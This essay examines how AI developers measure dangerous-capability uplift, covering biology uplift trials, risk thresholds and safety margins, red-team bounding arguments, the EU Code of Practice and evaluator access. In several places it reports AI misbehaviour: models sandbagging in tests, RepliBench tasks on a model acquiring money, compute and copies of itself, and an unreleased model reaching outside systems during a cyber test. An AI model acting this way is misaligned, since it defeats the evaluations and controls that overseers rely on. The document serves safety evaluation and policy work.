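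Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without models and 22.2% for experts. They also beat the experts on a test about human pathogens, but scored lower than the experts on one about molecular biology (25.3% compared with 32.5%).

The exception was a long virology task, on which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the published paper that describes the central method, so the control group already had what a model might otherwise have found for them. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result less reliable than the others. It still illustrates how much uplift depends on what the control group has.

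The models often did better alone than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the novices with models. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices with models 42.2%. The novices could have matched the best model by copying its answers, but they had to decide which model to trust and when. The earlier argument that a tool can't hurt a model that is free to ignore it fails for much the same reason. About half of the novices expressed uncertainty when they compared different models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher.

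People with models can also score higher than the models do alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. So the score of a model alone is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what somebody could do with it, at least while that person is still learning to use it.

### Why the laboratory result was smaller

Putting the three studies on the same scale shows how much their results differ. The odds ratios for the laboratory trial were calculated from the numbers of people who succeeded, and their intervals are approximate.

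| Study | Task | Internet only | With models | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer | About 5% | Over 17% | 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Writing a protocol | – | – | 4.7 (2.8–7.9) |
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 (0.2–3.0) |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells only | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.8 (0.9–3.5) |

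The laboratory interval is wide enough to overlap the other two slightly. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Two more successes in the group with models would have given it the higher rate.

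Hong and colleagues combined all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that access to AI models makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had chosen in advance. The group with AI models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is less convincing than it sounds because the steps are linked. For example, anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already completed the fifth.

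Even if the 1.4-fold estimate is right, it is far below the 3.5-fold gain on the computer tasks. Both trials offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain the difference. The physical work probably explains much of it. A grader can pass a written protocol that no one has carried out, while participants in the laboratory also had to recognise healthy cells and avoid contaminating them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because these skills are easier to learn by watching.

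But the models also gave wrong advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for DNA assembly. In this task, people first choose which pieces of DNA to join and how, which they can do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, and 12 went on to succeed. This made it seem that the plan was usually right and that people failed at the lab work.

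Many of those 56 had requested the correct pieces along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate of the physical step could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). If a better model had given all 60 a correct plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who got the plan right may also have been the most careful in the laboratory.

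Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could show more uplift. Their reanalysis supports this for planning errors, but 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so many failures would remain even with better planning advice.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that a lack of laboratory experience is a poor safeguard, because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people usually pick up through practice. The trial partly supports their argument. Its designers expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the control group managed it with only the internet. However, very few people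 in either group managed all three core tasks.

User skill matters too, though it is harder to measure. In the laboratory trial, 40% of people with models never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that novices in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model. Neither finding shows what would happen if people used models more, because determined participants may both ask more questions and work harder at the bench, while others may ask more questions because their work is going badly.

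### Money, hired help and automated laboratories

Hong and colleagues gave both groups a stocked laboratory, so the study did not test buying materials or setting up equipment. Outside the study, a novice would have to do both or pay someone else to do the work. GPT-4's exchange with a TaskRabbit worker was an early test of hiring help, though a person guided much of it. Later tests mostly cover one part of the process at a time.

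The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can get money and computing power as part of RepliBench, a set of tasks for assessing whether a model could copy itself to new computers. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing from a cloud provider. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at obtaining money and computing, and worse at copying themselves and keeping their access. The institute warns that the tasks are simplified and that models might not manage the real versions.

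People can also buy synthetic DNA and outsource parts of the laboratory work, with chatbots helping to coordinate the steps, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting. A test of this would need to include the suppliers, since they can refuse an order or ask who the customer is. As in the GPT-4 chemical purchase, the outcome may depend more on a supplier's checks than on the model.

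Automated laboratories could replace some skilled workers. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the instruments. In demonstrations, it improved a DNA synthesis process, stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, replaced supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The experiments involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells. Turner points out that the work doesn't show whether novices could do anything dangerous with such a laboratory, or how much it would help them.

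According to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*, OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. This shows that a model can improve a process when people give it the equipment, but not whether it could get the equipment itself.

Access to such a laboratory could greatly increase how much a model helps a novice, as the earlier invented figures illustrate. Suppose a novice can send the physical work to an automated laboratory that does it competently half the time. Without a model, the novice's chance of success is $10\%\times50\%=5\%$. With one, it is $80\%\times50\%=40\%$. The model therefore adds 35 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a novice working by hand. A trial of novices at the bench would miss most of this effect, because the model and the laboratory together raise the chance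 of success by much more than the sum of what each adds alone.

Testers can study part of this safely in simulation. *Words to World* (2026), a set of tests of how language models act in physical settings, includes a simulated automated biology laboratory. The model sees the laboratory through cameras and chooses one operation at a time, such as moving a liquid. The test software checks each operation for errors such as contamination or a wrong volume before running it. It hides the true contents of the containers and the timing of equipment faults, so the model has to look again when it is unclear whether a step worked. Testers can repeat a test many times with the same faults and budget. However, real laboratories also produce faults that the simulation's designers didn't think of.

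*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents have already outperformed the median expert on some laboratory-automation tasks. If so, evaluators may soon need two versions of the external resources stage for biology. In one, a person would do the physical work, and in the other, the person would only pay for it.

### Uplift as the main measure of risk

There is a good case for judging models mainly by uplift. A benchmark tests what a model knows, so experts must guess how much that would help someone. A trial measures the help directly, so its result reflects the user's confusion and the difficulty of the physical work. It also subtracts what people could have done without the model. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the people who ran the laboratory trial argues that it was informative because the result surprised most of the experts and led some to lower their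 estimates of the risk. The trial also gave later researchers a baseline for what novices can do without AI, on which experts had disagreed.

Trials are slow, however. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out during it. It ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR's post suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that developers can run on every model.

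Cost is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But a trial of a hard task may need far more people. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates without and with the model, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

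$$n=\frac{7.84\,\bigl[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

Detecting a doubling in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Measuring how far people get, instead of only whether they finish, requires fewer participants. However, it is less clear how much completing an intermediate step matters if the person never finishes the project.

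Researchers also can't ethically ask people to make a dangerous virus, so the participants produced a virus that carries a gene for a fluorescent protein. They did the steps as separate tasks and never combined them. These limits made the trial safer but less realistic. Participants could work only during the sessions, while an attacker could continue for months. But an attacker wouldn't get a free laboratory or tasks that researchers had simplified. It is therefore uncertain whether the trial understates or overstates the help a real novice would get.

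Most of this evidence also concerns novices. METR's post says that trials with teams of experts will be considerably harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Cybersecurity trials can cover a wider range of skill more easily. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 157 people to attempt hacking challenges with or without AI. It grouped them by skill to compare the uplift at different levels, although it still concentrated on lower-skilled attackers.

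An internet-only control group may also become less realistic as more people use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compares two models instead. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design measures what a new model adds for people who already have an older one. But if each new model adds a little, a series of such trials could show only small differences even as the total uplift over having no AI becomes large.

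Risk does not necessarily rise in proportion to uplift. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. The difference would make sense if much of the risk comes from accidents and from people who already have the skills, and if novices who master the laboratory work would still face other obstacles.

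## From test results to a decision

After running these tests, a developer has to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards first or stop. It compares the results with its thresholds and judges how far the tests may have understated what the model can do.

### Thresholds and margins

A threshold usually starts as a description, such as "can help a novice make a known weapon", and testers have to choose a score that represents it. Call this score $T$. If $S$ is the model's score today and $M$ is a margin for later improvements, the developer should act when

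$$S+M\ge T.$$

The score $S$ has to come from the stage that matches the attacker's resources. If the threshold $T$ concerns criminals who can rent servers, the test should give the model tools, a network to attack and a budget such criminals could afford. A test on a disconnected machine could produce a score that is far too low. But if the model reaches $T$ even in that test, the developer can act without running the more expensive one.

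Suppose a model scores 30 and the threshold is 50. With a margin of 8 points, the total is 38 and the model passes. With a margin of 26, the total is 56 and the developer has to act. Both margins come from METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4, in which a better scaffold added 8 points and OpenAI's post-training added 26 (25 by the rounded scores given earlier). METR's model and tasks were different, so neither figure is a recommended margin, but the example shows that the choice of margin alone can decide the outcome. Measurement error matters less here, since adding METR's 6-point margin of error to the total of 38 gives 44, which is still below the threshold.

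The right margin depends partly on who can change the model after the test. Anyone who can use a model can build a better scaffold for it, so every margin has to cover better scaffolds. The margin can leave out further training if only the developer can train the model and always tests it again afterwards. But if anyone can download the model, other people can train it without having to test the result, so a margin closer to 26 would make more sense.

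The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies that sign it to include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that did not bring out the model's full capabilities, how accurate similar assessments have been, and safeguards that fail. The code does not set the size of the margin, so each developer has to justify its own. It also requires at least one measurable risk tier that the model has not yet reached, so there is always another threshold to test against.

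A developer could base its margin on past experience. Suppose its last ten models gained 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 14 and 26 points in the six months after release. A margin of 14 would have covered nine of them. This is better than guessing, but past gains are a poor guide when a new kind of tool appears.

### When a test can put an upper limit on risk

No reasonable margin will help if testers missed most of what the model could already do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out when a test result can serve as an upper limit. The tester replaces the attacker with a stand-in who is at least as dangerous, which Redwood calls a *bounding adversary*. If the stand-in can't get the model to do the harmful task, the real attacker shouldn't be able to either:

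$$S_{\text{attacker}}\le S_{\text{red team}}<T.$$

The test shows whether the red team's score stays below $T$, but concluding that attackers would do no better requires a judgement about the people in both groups. Redwood's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists likely to attempt an attack and are individually more skilled. The contractors can also read the same published research on scaffolds and fine-tuning as the attackers.

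If the worry is that a model might cause harm by itself, testers use a stand-in, a version of the model trained or prompted to do the harmful task as well as it can. This also helps guard against a model deliberately underperforming in tests. Training on human examples may still not bring out a model's full ability, because the model's best method may not be one a person would use. Redwood notes, for example, that agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did.

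The argument holds only while conditions stay the same. A red team can't find all the better scaffolds and training methods that researchers will publish in the next few years, so Redwood suggests repeating the test as methods improve. This works if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can then restrict access after a worrying result, but the developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

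Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, agree that evaluators could assess misuse this way in principle. But they object that evaluators can't be sure of outdoing attackers, and they think it "extremely likely" that current evaluations overlook important methods of attack or under-elicit the model. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. If the threshold had been 50%, the model would have passed the original test even with a 26-point margin added to its score, for a total of 31%.

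States are the hardest attackers to imitate. They have money and experts, and their real abilities are secret, so evaluators can't tell how skilled a red team would need to be to imitate them. A large number of weaker attackers could also be a problem. If each of 100 groups had an independent 1% chance of finding a method that the red team missed, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would find it.

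One reply is that evaluators can have advantages attackers lack, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or permission to fine-tune it for the harmful task. Barnett and Thiergart accept this, provided nobody steals the model, but they doubt that developers' security is good enough to stop a determined state. They also accept that a state may not need a model no better than its own staff, although it might still want one to automate large-scale attacks.

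One could also reply that the Naptime result mostly counts against quick benchmarks. The low score came from a standard benchmark run, and the high one came from a serious attempt to build a better scaffold, which a good red team should make anyway. This suggests that red teams miss less when they put in more effort, though it doesn't show that the next one will find everything.

Redwood's argument therefore seems reasonable for a well-protected model and attackers with little skill or money. It is much weaker if anyone can download the model or if the attacker is a state. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators face a harder problem with a model that acts on its own, because the model may be better at using its abilities than evaluators are at drawing them out.

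### What developers have to test

The European code comes fairly close to a staged assessment. Its list of affordances and other sources of risk includes other AI models as tools, so it would cover the Frontier Model Forum's example of an attacker who combines two models. The list also includes the level of human oversight and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model.

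The code's appendix on elicitation sets two minimum requirements:

- Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the scenario they are assessing.
- They must match the expected use of the model, for example with an equivalent scaffold and tools. This includes products that the developer is planning or considering. It also includes products that already use similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

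A company that plans to sell a coding agent therefore can't test only a chatbot. It must also consider web access, even if its own product lacks it, when competitors' models already have it and customers could add it. The code lists ways to elicit more from a model, including changes to its tools, scaffold and computing budget, but it doesn't prescribe specific tools or a number of tokens.

Testers could use a more precise description of an attacker from another part of the code, on protecting models against theft. It describes a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the target. If such a group spent a tenth of the full €1 million on computing, it could pay for more than 200 attempts at Zero Energy with GPT-6 Astra, at the median cost of $429 per run. The model finished 11 attempts in AISI's test.

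A developer can skip some of this work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already passed. The new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must not differ in any other way that materially raises the risk. The code's PDF lists affordances among the characteristics to compare, but the Future of Life Institute's web copy leaves them out. The omission matters because a model with unchanged benchmark scores can become more dangerous when it gets new tools.

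Developers report their elicitation so unevenly that outsiders have started to track it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) checks what eight companies have published against the code's requirements. One entry records flexible token limits in cyber tests. In tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it records results that count a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeds.

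Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta isn't on the list. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it.

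American guidance is less binding. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), published through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a second draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the draft's practices as voluntary. The last step listed in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* is the processing of comments after the consultation closed in March 2025.

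The draft treats misuse as a chain of tasks, only some of which a model can help with. The risk also depends on the attacker's resources, on how other companies build the model into products, and on society's defences. For some harms, controls on physical materials may matter more than the model's capabilities. This supports testing at the external resources stage. However, the U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that testers may be unable to imitate an attacker's time, equipment and expertise, or that doing so may be unethical or too dangerous. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, a think tank's comments on the first draft, recommends taking the available affordances into account.

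Companies also set their own rules. Barnett and Thiergart examined several early frameworks and found that Anthropic's first policy and Google DeepMind's framework discussed a "safety buffer", a gap between the first warning signs and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's relied on such a gap without discussing it. The gap serves the same purpose as the margin $M$, so a developer that chooses it badly may not get a warning in time.

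OpenAI replaced its early framework in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* names research categories, which are areas where OpenAI is still developing its threat models and ways of eliciting capabilities. AI Lab Watch criticised the framework for specifying very little about the evaluations. Readers have to check each model's system card to find out which tools or budgets OpenAI used. OpenAI is therefore free to improve its tests, but outsiders can't check in advance whether it plans to test the right configuration.

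OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is closer to the European code in structure. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the code requires every signatory to assess. It also has sections on model reporting, outside experts and responsibility within the company. Developers without a framework can adapt the public-domain wording in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code, though METR left some sections as placeholders.

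### When to test again

A developer that follows the European code has to state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold. For example, it might write that it assumed the model would have no internet access and use at most 50 million tokens per task. If a new product gives the model internet access, the developer knows it has to test again.

The code's examples of such changes are further training, additional tools and more computing at run time. New uses, serious incidents and better evaluation methods can also require a new assessment. If a developer deliberately changes a model, it has to finish the assessment before the new version reaches the market. If someone else publishes a better scaffold, the developer has a reasonable amount of time to finish the assessment after it finds out. It also has to update its report on its most capable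 models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed.

Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at *trigger points* they choose in advance. A trigger could be a date, a certain amount of training, a larger run-time budget, a new group of users or a new affordance. UK AISI's automated agent tests would suit this purpose because they are quick and already include tools.

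The margin also determines how long a result lasts. If better elicitation could add $e$ points at once, and new public tools add another $r$ points each month, the score will reach the threshold after

$$\Delta t=\frac{T-S-e}{r}\text{ months}.$$

In the earlier example, $T-S$ is 20 points. If $e$ is 8 and $r$ is 2, the result lasts six months, the same as the code's reporting interval. If tools instead improve by 5 points a month, the result lasts less than two and a half months, so testing every six months would be too infrequent.

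A fixed testing schedule suits steady improvement better than sudden jumps. The Naptime scaffold added 66 points at once, which such a schedule would have caught only by luck. Barnett and Thiergart describe a similar problem with warning signs. A developer may plan to act when a model shows an easier ability that the developer expects to appear before the dangerous one, but a single improvement, such as a new way to elicit capabilities, could bring out both at once. Developers therefore need to follow what others publish as well as test on a schedule.

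### What outside evaluators need to see

Signatories of the code generally need outside evaluators as well as their own. They can do without outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if they search properly and find nobody qualified. In the second case, they have to treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty, which in effect means a larger safety margin.

Outside evaluators can't test a configuration that the developer won't give them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from information about it and time to test it. The paper proposes three levels and matches them to different standards in the European code.

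| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the output | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | See some internal values, such as the probability of each token | Substantial | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | See all internal values and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or when release depends on the results |

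Even without seeing inside the model, evaluators can learn a lot from a helpful-only version with the filters switched off. If they can also read the model's written reasoning, they can better tell whether it refused a task or failed at it. Evaluators who have to wait for the public release may face safeguards that hide what the model can do and usage limits that keep them from collecting enough data. Their results also come too late to affect the release.

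Information may matter as much as access in a staged assessment. Evaluators need to know how the developer will deploy the model and what the developer's internal tests found. If they don't know which scaffold and tools the developer used, they can't tell whether a difference between their score and the developer's comes from the model or the set-up. They also need to know whether they are testing the final version. ARC did not have the final version when it tested GPT-4.

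Time is often the tightest limit. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester could complete only three runs of that length in a week, one after another. Running many copies at once gives more data, but it doesn't help a tester who has to read the failures, fix the scaffold and start again.

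Giving evaluators more access creates risks. An evaluator could misuse or leak a model without safeguards, and token probabilities can reveal details such as a model's size. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and legal agreements. These measures are routine in other industries, but they take staff time, which may be an obstacle for a company rushing to release a model.

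Evaluators also need to be free to publish. When independent evaluators test a model after release, the code bars developers from retaliating against those who follow the rules and, normally, from delaying publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's right to review METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication shows why such terms matter.

### Who should test when several firms are involved

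Suppose one company supplies a model, a second sells an agent that connects it to databases, and a hospital gives the agent access to patient records. One view is that safety is a property of the whole system, so whoever puts the parts together should test it. Only the hospital knows which records the agent can read and which commands need approval. The model's developer can't test every product built on the model, and a test of the model alone could miss problems caused by the harness. In ClawsBench, for example, the same model acted unsafely far more often in one harness than in another.

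The American draft partly supports this view. It says that design decisions by companies further along the supply chain can change the risk, and it assigns roles to cloud providers, hosting platforms, app stores and others. But it puts most of the responsibility on the original developer, who knows the most about the model and can reduce risks before they spread to many products.

There are other good reasons to give the developer a duty to test. The hospital probably can't obtain a helpful-only version, fine-tune the model or hire a red team. If 1,000 companies each ran a full test at 50 units of effort, as in the earlier example, they would use 50,000 units, much of it on the same questions. Most importantly, attackers put together their own systems. If somebody connects a model to hacking software at home, no other company or hospital could have tested the combination, so only the developer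 can test for that in advance.

The developer and the companies that build on its model therefore both need to test it, but with different tools, access and resources. The developer should test the model with the best tools that attackers and ordinary customers can easily obtain, and should publish the assumptions behind its results. Companies that build on the model can start from those results and test only what they add, such as their own accounts, networks and data. The hospital could rely on the developer's tests of whether the model can hack, and would only need to check what the agent could do with the hospital's passwords.

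The European code applies only to providers of models, not to systems themselves, though it asks providers to consider foreseeable systems. The AI Act's threshold is also based on the model, because the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code, the experts who led the drafting warn that hundreds of models may cross this line within a few years, although they wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They suggest adding criteria based on capability. The training threshold could also miss some dangerous systems, because a smaller model can partly make up for less training with more computing at run time, as in MIRI's estimate.

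Suppliers of specialised tools are harder to include. The American draft leaves out smaller models for particular fields, though it acknowledges that people can misuse them. If an agent operates a protein-design program for people without expertise, the program's supplier may never see that agent. The agent's developer can test the two together more easily, at least for well-known programs, because it can use a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests.

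### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI's framework has two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. When the framework came out in 2025, AI Lab Watch noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what it would do about a model at the Critical level.

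On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It based this on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. On 1 September, according to Axios, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities.

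OpenAI therefore responded before it was sure that the model had crossed the threshold. "Cannot rule out" works much like the condition $S+M\ge T$, under which the developer acts even though $S$ may still be below $T$. This puts the burden on the developer to show that the model is safe. The rule is sensible when a mistake could do great harm, but a developer with weak tests may have to restrict a harmless model.

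The classification affected OpenAI's own research as well as its customers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company tightened sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cyber test. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began another revision of its framework. If a model may be able to break out of a test environment, even testing it at the system access stage is risky.

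Limiting Astra's full capabilities to a small group changes who can use them but leaves the model just as capable. For everyone else, safety depends on safeguards, and AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The European code requires developers who rely on safeguards to test them against jailbreaks and fine-tuning, because a capability test with the safeguards switched off can't measure how well they work.

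Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, depended on two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns giving people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The two parts of that finding need different evidence. A developer can treat a model as having reached CB-1 as a precaution, and if the developer is wrong, the main consequence is unnecessary safeguards. If the developer wrongly concludes that a model hasn't reached CB-2, it may leave out safeguards that the model needs. A conclusion that a model is below CB-2 therefore depends more on the margin and on whether the testers were good enough stand-ins for attackers.

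Those stand-ins would need to be experts with money and a laboratory, since novices are unlikely to develop a novel weapon even with good advice. Studies with experts are harder to run than those with novices, and nobody can safely carry out the complete task. On a cyber range, by contrast, a model can attempt the whole attack and a program can check whether it succeeded. Anthropic would have to reconsider CB-2 if a new design tool or an automated laboratory made the missing steps easier, even with no change to Opus 5.5.
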